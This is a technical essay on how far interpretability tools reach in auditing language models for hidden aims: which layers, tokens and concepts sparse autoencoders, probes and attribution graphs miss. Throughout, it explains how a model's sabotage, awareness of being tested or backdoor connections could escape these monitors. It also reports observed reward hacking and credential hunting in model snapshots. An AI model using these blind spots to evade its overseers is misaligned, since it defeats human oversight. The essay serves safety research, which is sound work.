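A team that reads one site at every token in one snapshot covers one activation in 1,800. If it reads that site at only 50 of the tokens, it covers one in 3.6 million. These fractions overstate how much the team misses, because activations at neighbouring layers share much of their content.

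### What one site in the residual stream contains

A developer can reasonably defend reading the residual stream at a single layer, because the stream is a running sum of module outputs. A reading after layer 40 includes contributions from 80 of the model's 120 modules. If the model represents an aim somewhere in the first 40 layers and keeps that representation in the stream, the reading contains it.

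Examining a single site can be enough to find something. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) describes an SAE for one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. One of its latents, which Anthropic labelled "strategic manipulation", fired while the model searched a filesystem for the criteria by which its task would be scored. But the defence of examining only one site has several gaps when the claim is that something is absent.

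Most obviously, the remaining 40 modules come later. The logit lens, a simple way to read a middle layer, converts its activation directly into a prediction of the next token. *J-Space* points out that this is what the model would predict if every later layer contributed nothing. A model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has might represent "spider" at layer 40 and "eight" only at layer 50. Similarly, it could recognise a safety evaluation by layer 40 and compute its response in later layers.

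Reading layer 40 at more tokens can still miss information that the model computes in later layers. When a head at layer 51 attends to earlier tokens, it uses their residual streams as they entered layer 51. Nothing passes from layer 50 at one token to layer 40 at the next, except through the text the model writes. In principle, information confined to the last 20 layers could persist for thousands of tokens without appearing at layer 40.

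A module can also remove what an earlier one added. Suppose the MLP at layer 10 adds a vector v, meaning "this is a test". At layer 20, another module reads v and adds w, meaning "be careful". The MLP at layer 30 then adds −v. At layer 40 only w is left, and it looks harmless. Reading a later layer includes the output of more modules, but more of what earlier modules added may have been erased, so no single depth avoids both problems.

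Even if v is not erased, it could become hard to find. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lengths of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If v has length 1 and the activation at layer 10 has length 10, v accounts for 1% of its squared length. If the activation has grown to length 100 by layer 40, v accounts for only 0.01%, and a dictionary trained there would barely reduce its reconstruction error by using a latent for v. Normalisation also shrinks v's influence on later modules, but layer 20 has already used v by then.

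### Attention patterns and expert routing

The residual stream records what an attention head copied but not where it looked. In a 2025 update, Anthropic describes each head in terms of two matrices. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it reads from them and writes. For token i, the head's output is

output_i = Σ_j A_ij · V h_j

where A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, h_j is the activation the head reads at token j, and V is the OV matrix. The QK circuit sets the weights A. Different weights can produce the same output, for example when a head divides its attention between two tokens with identical content instead of concentrating on one.

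An induction head, which continues repeated sequences, shows why the weights matter. If the current token is X, the head attends to a token that followed an earlier X and copies it. Its output contains the copied token, but the rule for choosing that token is in the QK circuit. Similarly, a head could attend to the line of a prompt that reveals a safety test and copy only a general signal to be cautious. A dictionary trained on that head's output could have an accurate latent for caution but none for the test.

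McDougall and colleagues train one SAE on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer. This helps with attention superposition, where features are spread across several heads, but the SAE still doesn't reconstruct the attention weights. If each layer has 64 heads and every token can attend to all earlier ones, a context of 100,000 tokens produces about 19 trillion attention weights.

Mixture-of-experts models add another choice that the count of 180 sites leaves out. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 128 experts and runs eight at a time, about 1.4 trillion combinations are possible. The MLP output contains the weighted sum of the eight chosen experts' outputs, and the other 120 don't run. A team could read that output on millions of tokens without ever activating an expert that handles some unusual kind of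 input. The team could at least report how often each of the model's 7,680 experts ran during the analysis, which would take little compute to record.

### Which tokens the analysis reads

The sum at one token includes only what the modules wrote at that token. Information stays at its original token until an attention head copies it to another, as a previous-token head does from each token to the next. A team that reads only the last token of a prompt can therefore miss a result that the model computed and stored at a token halfway through the prompt.

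For Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded the highest value that each chosen latent reached anywhere in a transcript and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. This covers every position at the chosen layer, but the maximum is harder to interpret in long transcripts. Suppose each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a latent over the threshold. A transcript of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and one of a million tokens has a 63% chance. Raising the threshold for long transcripts reduces false flags but can also exclude weaker signs of a real problem.

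Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a study of how often the model internally represented that something would grade its work. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each transcript and examined them with a natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes how Anthropic builds this tool by training Claude to explain its own activations in words.

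If signs of the grader appear on a share q of the tokens, the chance that 50 random tokens miss all of them is

(1 − q)⁵⁰

This is about 0.5% when q is 10%, 61% when q is 1%, and 95% when q is 0.1%. The sample is suitable for measuring a belief that affects a whole transcript, which is roughly what the researchers wanted to do. They also checked the results with probes. The sample would be a poor way to look for a decision that the model makes once.

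### Features spread over several layers

An examination using separate dictionaries at all 180 sites would still be incomplete. McDougall and colleagues explain that in cross-layer superposition a single feature is distributed over several layers, so SAEs trained on each layer independently can give only a partial picture.

Suppose four MLPs each add a feature of size 1 along the same direction, plus unrelated interference of typical size 1. In each MLP's output, the feature is no larger than the typical interference. In the sum of the four outputs, the feature has size 4, while the interference, if independent, has typical size √4 = 2. A dictionary for the residual stream after the last of these MLPs could therefore pick up a feature that dictionaries for the four MLP outputs all miss. But if two of the MLPs come before layer 40 and two after it, the feature at layer 40 is only about 1.4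 times as large as the interference.

A crosscoder tackles this by training one dictionary on several layers together. In the version that McDougall and colleagues released, each latent reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct the activations at that layer and all later ones in the set. If z_l is the list of latents that read from layer l, the reconstruction at layer m is

ĥ_m = Σ D_(l→m) z_l, summed over the layers l up to m

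A feature that continues through the network then needs only one latent instead of a new one at each layer. This is hard to scale because every pair of layers, including each layer paired with itself, needs its own matrix D. Four layers need 10 matrices, and 60 layers need 1,830. With 32,768 latents reading from each layer and activations of 4,096 numbers, the 1,830 matrices have about 246 billion entries, compared with about 8 billion for separate dictionaries for the same layers.

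McDougall and colleagues exploited sparsity to make the computation needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The matrices still have to fit in memory, so the researchers split them across many devices. They released crosscoders for only four layers of each model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer and reconstruct the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Tools like these are used to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches a particular output.

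### What open suites and developers read

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first public suite of SAEs, it noted that SAE research before 2024 had mainly dealt with tiny models or one layer of a larger one. That suite, *Gemma Scope* (2024), covers every layer and sublayer of two models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For the 27-billion-parameter model in the same series, Google's *Gemma Scope* model card lists SAEs at only three of the 46 layers. Llama Scope, which Engels and colleagues used alongside *Gemma Scope*, covers the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B.

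The successor from McDougall and colleagues extends full layer coverage to a 27-billion-parameter model. It has dictionaries of up to about 256,000 latents for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. Dictionaries with a million latents are available only for the residual stream at the four layers used for the crosscoders. By Templeton and colleagues' relation, a concept would have to be about four times as common to have the same chance of a latent in a 256,000-latent dictionary as in a million-latent one.

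*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has given basic research on tools like SAEs a lower priority. Other people can still build suites for newer models, such as the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, which covers the residual stream at every layer of a small Gemma 4 model. But one entry in its published results, for layer 8, uses an average of 1,151 active latents to explain 97% of the variance in activations that have only 1,536 coordinates. If the finished dictionaries resemble that entry, they are close to the range where reconstruction is trivial, and an auditor would learn little from having them at every layer.

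| Model | Who published the analysis | Where it read | Version and texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | *Gemma Scope* | Every layer and sublayer | Pretrained models, general text |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | Layers 10, 22 and 34 of 46 | Pretrained model |
| Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27B | McDougall and colleagues | Three sites at every layer | Pretrained and chat versions, text only |
| Gemma 4 E2B | *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas* | Residual stream at every layer | Chat version |
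| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | One layer for the SAE, about two thirds of the way through | Early versions, with transcripts from training and coding work |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Layer not stated for the monitoring | Transcripts from most of post-training |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) | Layer not stated | An earlier snapshot, with transcripts that other monitors had flagged |

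The dictionaries for large proprietary models have come from different depths: the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview by adding vectors to its activations, sometimes at several layers, so the full analysis covered more of the model than the dictionary did. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic combined SAE latents with attribution graphs and a model that answers questions about activations.

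Anthropic later greatly expanded the range of training stages and inputs it monitored. For Mythos Preview, the company sampled transcripts from post-training at intervals. For Mythos 5, it ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training and applied the natural language autoencoder to transcripts that looked concerning. The description of the monitoring names no layers, so a reader still can't work out what share of the network it covers.

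Open suites therefore cover nearly all layers of small and medium-sized models, mostly on ordinary text and chats, while Anthropic's analyses cover frontier models doing realistic work as agents, but at few or unspecified layers. A developer can't combine the two kinds of coverage in a safety case, because finding no dangerous latent at layer 10 of Gemma 3, for example, is no evidence about layer 10 of Claude.

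### Earlier versions and unfamiliar inputs

A dictionary or probe may also come from a different version of the model than the one customers use. Anthropic warns that its analyses of Mythos Preview used various early versions, whose behaviour may not fully represent the final model. The study of graders used a version that differed from the released Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results. The Opus 5 activations came from an earlier snapshot.

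There is some evidence that dictionaries carry over well between versions of a model. McDougall and colleagues adapt the pretrained model's dictionary to chat models by briefly training it on the chat model's own responses. They cite earlier DeepMind work in which most latents survived this transfer and the dictionaries kept their reconstruction quality. This is encouraging for a developer whose dictionary is a few weeks out of date, although the procedure still involves updating the dictionary on the new model.

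Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual latents in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, so good reconstruction doesn't establish that a latent still has the same effect. These effects can also be complicated. In a transcript where the model had hunted for credentials, moderately strengthening a latent for unsafe and risky code led the model to refuse, while weakening it led the model to continue by ordinary means. Both changes reduced the hunting. If training changed the link between that latent and refusal, a monitor could still read the latent correctly, but the same reading would imply different behaviour.

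Concerning properties can also become more common as training continues. Anthropic compared how the pretrained and post-trained versions of Mythos Preview continued the same transcripts and found that cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour had increased the most. In the other study, awareness of graders increased during training. An early snapshot may therefore understate both problems in the released model.

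A developer could check an old dictionary by measuring its FVU on the final model, and a large rise would be a clear warning. An unchanged FVU would be much less informative, because an aim acquired in the last week of training could resemble the rare sabotage feature, which added only about a millionth of the variance. Training the dictionary again on the model the developer intends to release is more reliable.

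The kind of input matters in a similar way. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text for the pretrained models and on responses to user prompts from two public collections for the chat models. Some Gemma 3 models also accept images, so their dictionaries have to handle a kind of activation that was absent from their training data. This sometimes works. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on both text and pictures of the same thing, even though their SAE was trained only on text. But if the model uses a concept only for images, or only when it reads a tool's output, the training text has no counterpart from which the SAE could learn it. Anthropic's transcripts do include tool use, and the "strategic manipulation" latent fired there.

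### The cost of reading everything

*Gemma Scope* contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. Training them took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. For the 60-layer model, with 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, saving the activations for 8 billion tokens takes

8 billion × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 66 terabytes per site

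or about 12 petabytes for all 180 sites. A developer can avoid the storage by running the model again whenever it needs the activations, but it then pays for the extra runs.

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers must choose between examining more places in the model and finding rarer features. For a given number of training tokens, the compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to its number of latents. The compute for one dictionary with 16 million latents could instead train 180 dictionaries with about 89,000 latents each. By Templeton and colleagues' relation, and ignoring dead latents, the large dictionary would have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 16 million tokens, while each small one would have an even chance only for a concept that appears at least once in 89,000.

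Which is better depends on where the hidden aim is likely to be. If the model writes it to the residual stream early and keeps it there, the single large dictionary is more likely to find it. If the aim appears only briefly, or only in the last few layers, the large dictionary could miss it however many latents it has.

A linear probe for one concept needs about 4,096 weights at each site, or roughly 740,000 for the whole model, while a single dictionary with 131,000 latents has more than a billion. A team that already knows which concept it wants to detect and has examples of it can therefore probe every site with little compute.

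## When an explanation of a computation is complete

Dictionaries and probes show what a model represents, but a hidden aim causes harm through how the model uses those representations. An auditor would also want to know which parts of the network act on which others to produce the output. Researchers usually describe these interactions as a circuit. It is hard to tell whether a circuit is complete, because a model can have several ways of producing the same output.

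### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced three tests for explanations. It applied them to the name task that Makelov and colleagues later used to evaluate dictionaries, in which GPT-2 small has to end a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once. The circuit the paper describes has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and a third group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

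To run the circuit by itself, they knock out every other head by replacing its output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This erases any sign of which name came up twice but keeps the grammar. They score performance by F, the average logit difference, which is how far the model's raw score for the correct name exceeds its score for the wrong one. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit after they also knock out a set K of its parts. The circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model:

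|F(M) − F(C)| is small

It is complete if the two stay close whichever of the circuit's parts one knocks out of both:

|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of C

It is minimal if every part v makes a difference, at least once some other parts are gone:

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large for some K

Suppose a model has two separate paths that can each produce the right answer, and the score F is 4 if at least one path works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only path 1 is perfectly faithful because it scores 4, the same as the model. But if path 1 is removed from both, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 4 through path 2, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both paths is complete. It is also minimal, because once either path is gone, removing any part of the other lowers F from 4 to 0.

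If both paths led to sabotage, a developer who knew only about path 1 could explain every act of sabotage seen so far, disable that path, and still have a model that sabotages. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

Their final circuit, which includes the backup heads, achieves 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. That result depends on the MLPs as well as the circuit's 26 heads, because they left every MLP in place, and the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. A full test of completeness would cover about 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps, but a search that built up a subset one head at a time found gaps of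 up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test. A simpler circuit without the backups had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the final one, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor the less complete circuit.

These tests have weaknesses. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* notes that completeness includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so a bad completeness score doesn't show which of the two is lacking. A circuit can also look incomplete because it contains extra parts that hurt its performance. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) cite work that found faithfulness scores highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers disable parts of the model.

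Whether an explanation is complete also depends on which outputs it has to reproduce. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce a model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. A circuit that matches the model on those tokens could still omit whatever produces an unlikely but dangerous one.

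Redundant parts are easy to miss when researchers only break things. They can also start from a broken run, in which the model reads a corrupted input, and restore one part at a time:

| How two parts combine | Breaking one in a normal run | Restoring one in a broken run |
|---|---|---|
| OR (either is enough) | No change | Output recovers |
| AND (both are necessary) | Output fails | No change |
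| Adder (effects add up) | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two procedures to find all three kinds of gate. Testing one part at a time can still miss redundancy between longer paths. If the output needs either A and B together or C and D together, then neither breaking A alone nor restoring A alone changes the output.

### Causal scrubbing

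Knocking parts out shows which ones matter but not what they compute. Causal scrubbing tests a claim about the content of each part:

1. State which property of the input each part is supposed to compute, and which parts shouldn't matter.
2. For a given input, choose a random substitute for each part that matters. The substitute must agree with the original input on the property that the part is supposed to compute.
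3. Run the model with each part's activation taken from its substitute, working back from the output so that everything feeding into a part also fits the hypothesis. Parts that shouldn't matter can take their activations from any input.
4. Compare the loss on the original input with the loss of the unmodified model.

If the hypothesis is right, the substitutions remove only information the model doesn't use, so performance doesn't drop. Researchers report the result as loss recovered, measured against a baseline in which the output comes from an unrelated input. If the baseline loss is 4.0, the loss after the substitutions is 1.6 and the unmodified model's loss is 1.0, the hypothesis recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 difference, or 80%.

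Wang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment of the same kind. They suspected that the heads that detect a repeated name pass on its position rather than the name itself. The logit difference hardly changed when they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different name in the same position. When they changed the position, it fell almost as much as when they replaced the outputs of the next group of heads in the circuit.

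A vague hypothesis can get a perfect score in causal scrubbing. If someone claims that every part of the model depends on the whole input, the only valid substitute for an input is that same input, so the test changes nothing and recovers 100% without explaining anything. Researchers should therefore report how specific the hypothesis was alongside a recovery score, just as they should report L0 alongside a variance score. They should also report which inputs they used. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) defines a claim as one that certain paths carry the relationship between input and output *on a given distribution*.

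### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues worked out one circuit by hand, using whole attention heads as its parts. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that works on any prompt and uses dictionary latents as the parts. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so they approximate a step of the computation rather than a single activation. A cross-layer transcoder shares latents between layers, as a crosscoder does. Each latent reads from one layer and can help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

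A replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP. Replacing every MLP is a harsher test than replacing one, because each layer's errors disturb the inputs to the next. With 10 million latents, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

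To study one prompt, researchers can build a local replacement model. They record the transcoder's reconstruction error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed vector. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values in the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

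With these things fixed, latents affect each other linearly. An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the likely output tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is how strongly s fires and w_(s→t) adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches an error node stops there.

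### How much of a graph is error

Two scores measure how much the errors contribute. The first step is to take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. If P is the resulting matrix, then P² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, P³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

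Let g_n be node n's total influence on the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. (An output token's own g is its probability.) Let e_n be the share of n's input that comes directly from error nodes. Then

replacement score = Σ g_n, summed over the prompt's tokens

completeness score = Σ g_n(1 − e_n) / Σ g_n, summed over latents and output tokens

All influence on the output starts at either a prompt token or an error, and the replacement score is the share that starts at a prompt token. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same definitions to graphs in which only grouped latents count as explained.

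The completeness score counts each step separately, whereas the replacement score counts only whole paths without errors. If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, completeness is 0.8 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.8 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.33 for five. Cross-layer transcoders help mainly by shortening the paths. On one prompt, the average path length was 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

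Later open-source work reports higher scores. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports scores for two circuits that answer questions about capitals.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
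| 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Grouped latents, two circuits about capitals | about 0.83 | about 0.53 |

The differences between these rows don't show progress, because the models and prompts differ. Draye and colleagues tried to train directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so developers still train for low reconstruction error and hope that this also improves the graphs.

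Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, got better graphs by letting the transcoder use more of its active latents on the layers that are hardest to reconstruct. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to 27.1%, from 27.6% with an equal number of active latents per layer, and they report higher replacement and completeness scores. With equal numbers, the FVU exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and the new method lowered it there by less than two percentage points. If a hidden aim operates in the middle of the network, it is therefore in the layers that are explained least well.

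A high score can also hide a large contribution from error when the other inputs mostly cancel. Suppose a latent receives +10 and −9 from other latents and +1 from an error. The error makes up 5% of the input by absolute value, but half of the net input of 2. The scores also don't measure how well anyone understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because it leaves no error, even though neurons are often hard to interpret.

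Researchers then prune the graphs to make them readable. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds. In one example, keeping 95% of node influence left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues discuss are even smaller. The researchers deliberately don't score these diagrams because they omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

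Even a graph without errors could describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. For one prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into a few early latents, which made the graph simpler but also less accurate if the model really uses the chain.

To check for such differences, the researchers disturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers. Predictions about individual latents were more accurate. Over 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first in the original model. A developer can therefore use a graph to find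 mechanisms worth testing, but has to confirm them in the original model.

Errors can also dominate on the prompts an auditor cares about. One test prompt used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request.

### Explaining where the model looks

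Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs essentially useless in many cases where the interesting part of the computation happens in attention. For example, Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt but left out the step in which the model worked out that 1945 was the right year. Such gaps don't lower a replacement score, since it is calculated with the frozen patterns taken as given. If a model sabotaged a task only after attending to a line that showed nobody was watching, the graph could trace the sabotage to that line without explaining why the model attended to it.

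Attention scores can be split up in terms of latents. Before the scores become weights, the score that token i gives token j is h_iᵀQh_j, where Q is the head's QK matrix. If the activations are sums of latents with strengths a_m and b_n and directions d_m and d_n, the score is

h_iᵀQh_j = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (d_mᵀQd_n)

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at each token. In an induction head, for example, Anthropic expects a large term when one latent represents the current token and the other represents that the same token came just before the position to copy from. But if 100 latents are active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. The behaviour being explained may also be spread over several heads. Draye and colleagues' software still freezes the attention patterns, but they cite a 2025 method for attributing attention and plan to add such a method.

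### Decomposing or simplifying the weights

Two other approaches avoid approximating the model's activations with a dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix W into simple components and a remainder R:

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_n + R

In principle, this method treats attention and MLPs alike, since both consist of weight matrices. Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such methods had had initial success in small-scale settings. Braun and colleagues' language model was also small, and their compute-equivalent figure of 82% measures how much the split preserves, not how much of the computation people can understand.

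The alternative is to train a model that is easier to explain. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training as one such method of interpretability by design. It keeps most weights at zero, so each neuron has few connections. A neuron with 4,096 inputs would have only about 41 if 99% of its weights were zero. Tracing those inputs back two steps would then mean checking about 1,700 routes instead of 17 million.

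Restricting a model to sparse weights is likely to reduce its capability somewhat for a given amount of compute, partly because current hardware is built for dense matrices. An explanation of a weight-sparse model can support a safety case for that model, but a developer that releases an ordinary dense model would have to show that the dense one works the same way.

### From one prompt to others

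If a graph for one prompt had no errors, included attention, and passed every intervention test, the developer could make a strong presence claim, namely that the model contains the mechanism the graph describes and used it on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point but can be far off elsewhere.

Even a small change to the input can leave an explanation incomplete, as Wang and colleagues' circuit shows. Knowing that the model detects a repeated name, they added a sentence that also repeated the other name. The model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. They had predicted this weakness from the circuit, which supports their explanation, but they did not fully understand what the model did on the new sentences. Some heads now attended to the extra name, a pattern absent from the sentences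 originally analysed.

A model can also produce the same output with different latents active. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve.

Generalising is much safer when researchers can run every input. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 require only 10,000 prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot when each latent fired. They found parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Even for addition, they had mislabelled several latents when they judged them only from ordinary text. Developers can't test an agent for sabotage this exhaustively, because they can't list every situation in which it might sabotage its work.

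The connections between latents offer another way past single prompts. The direct weight V_st from latent s to latent t is the same on every input, so a map of these weights might reveal a backdoor without the trigger. The difficulty is interference, because millions of latents share the residual stream and many have large weights between them that never affect anything. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by how often two latents fire together:

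filtered weight = V_st · (mean of a_s·a_t) / (mean of a_t)

This made the connections much easier to interpret. But the filtered weight is zero if the two latents never fire together on the sampled text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that never fired together in about 150 million tokens. Most of these may be interference, but a connection that is active only when a secret phrase appears would look the same, and the filter would remove it.

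The graphs also show only active latents, although a model's behaviour can depend on suppressed ones. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, which are active by default and suppressed when it recognises a name. Explaining why it invents facts requires knowing why those latents were off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they knew to make that comparison only because they already suspected that familiarity mattered.

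## Choosing which concepts to search for

The researchers who found Haiku's suppressed "can't answer" latents already had a suspicion to test. Most searches for a dangerous mechanism also start from a concept that somebody thought of. Concept coverage is the share of safety-relevant concepts for which an analyst has a working detector:

concept coverage = concepts with a working detector / all safety-relevant concepts

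A developer can count the concepts it has working detectors for, but not all the concepts that matter. Suppose it lists 20 concepts, such as sabotage, bioweapons and awareness of being tested, and has working detectors for 12. It covers 60% of its list, but if another 20 concepts matter and nobody has thought of them, it covers only 30% of what matters. The percentage also depends on how finely the list divides concepts. A detector that catches only outright lies counts as full coverage of deception if deception is a single entry, but as one fifth if the list splits deception into five kinds.

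### Named concepts and labelled latents

To build a probe, a team collects activations from texts with and without the concept, then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

w·h + b

is high when the concept is present. The probe fires when the score passes a threshold. The team has to name the concept and find labelled examples first, so it will miss any idea that nobody listed.

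The alternative is to train a dictionary first and label its latents afterwards. Training uses no list of concepts, so the dictionary can reveal something nobody was looking for. In a Google DeepMind project published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set turned out to contain questions. This revealed a flaw in their data rather than something about the model, and they may not have needed a dictionary to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods without SAEs were about as good at finding such flaws.

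The team uses a list of concepts again when it reads the labels. Nobody studies 32,768 labels with equal care, so the team searches for words like "sabotage" or asks a language model to flag anything suspicious. Either method can miss a label that sounds harmless.

The labels are also imprecise. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote that a latent often fires on only one of two texts that its label fits equally well, such as a "flower" latent that responds to only one kind of flower. To measure this, its researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept, such as pastel colours or a person deceiving another person. Claude then looked at other texts on which a latent fires and predicted which sentence of the pair would activate it. The test used only latents that fired on exactly one of the two sentences, so it can't measure how often a latent fires on neither sentence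 even though one contains its concept.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A detector's sensitivity is the chance that it fires when the concept is present, and its specificity is the chance that it does not fire when the concept is absent. Anthropic instead uses "specificity" to mean precision, the share of firings that are correct.

Suppose a deception detector is 99% specific but only 40% sensitive, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain deception:

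| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts with deception | 40 | 60 |
| 9,900 transcripts without | 99 | 9,801 |

The detector is right about 98.4% of the transcripts, but a detector that never fires would be right about 99%. Each transcript had a 1% chance of containing deception before the test, and if the detector does not flag it, that chance is still about 0.6%. If the detector were instead 99% sensitive and 40% specific, a negative result would lower the chance to about 0.03%, but the detector would also raise 5,940 false alarms. High sensitivity makes a negative result useful evidence of absence, while poor specificity mostly creates extra work.

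Running a weak detector on more text helps only if its misses are independent. If a model deceives in ten transcripts and the detector has an independent 40% chance of catching each one, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But misses caused by feature absorption aren't independent. If a latent never fires on deception of evaluators, it will miss every such transcript, however many are checked.

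### Anthropic's test of its own latents

Precision is easier to measure than sensitivity, because researchers only have to read the texts on which a latent fires. To measure sensitivity, they need another way to find texts that contain the concept. In July 2024, Anthropic tried using Claude for this on four latents that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions.

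For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance. The researchers spot-checked the ratings by hand and kept snippets that scored at least 9. They then ran the model on each snippet within a context of 2,048 tokens and counted the concept as detected if the latent was active on any token of the snippet, which is a generous standard because a single weak activation is enough.

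The highlighted latents still didn't fire on most of the relevant snippets. The one for brain sciences didn't fire anywhere in a passage Claude had rated 10, about proteins that stop nerve fibres from regrowing. The one for tourist attractions missed a passage about flying over Angkor Wat. Each highlighted latent ranked in the top 0.1% to 10% of the dictionary for sensitivity to its concept, so other latents detected the same concept much better.

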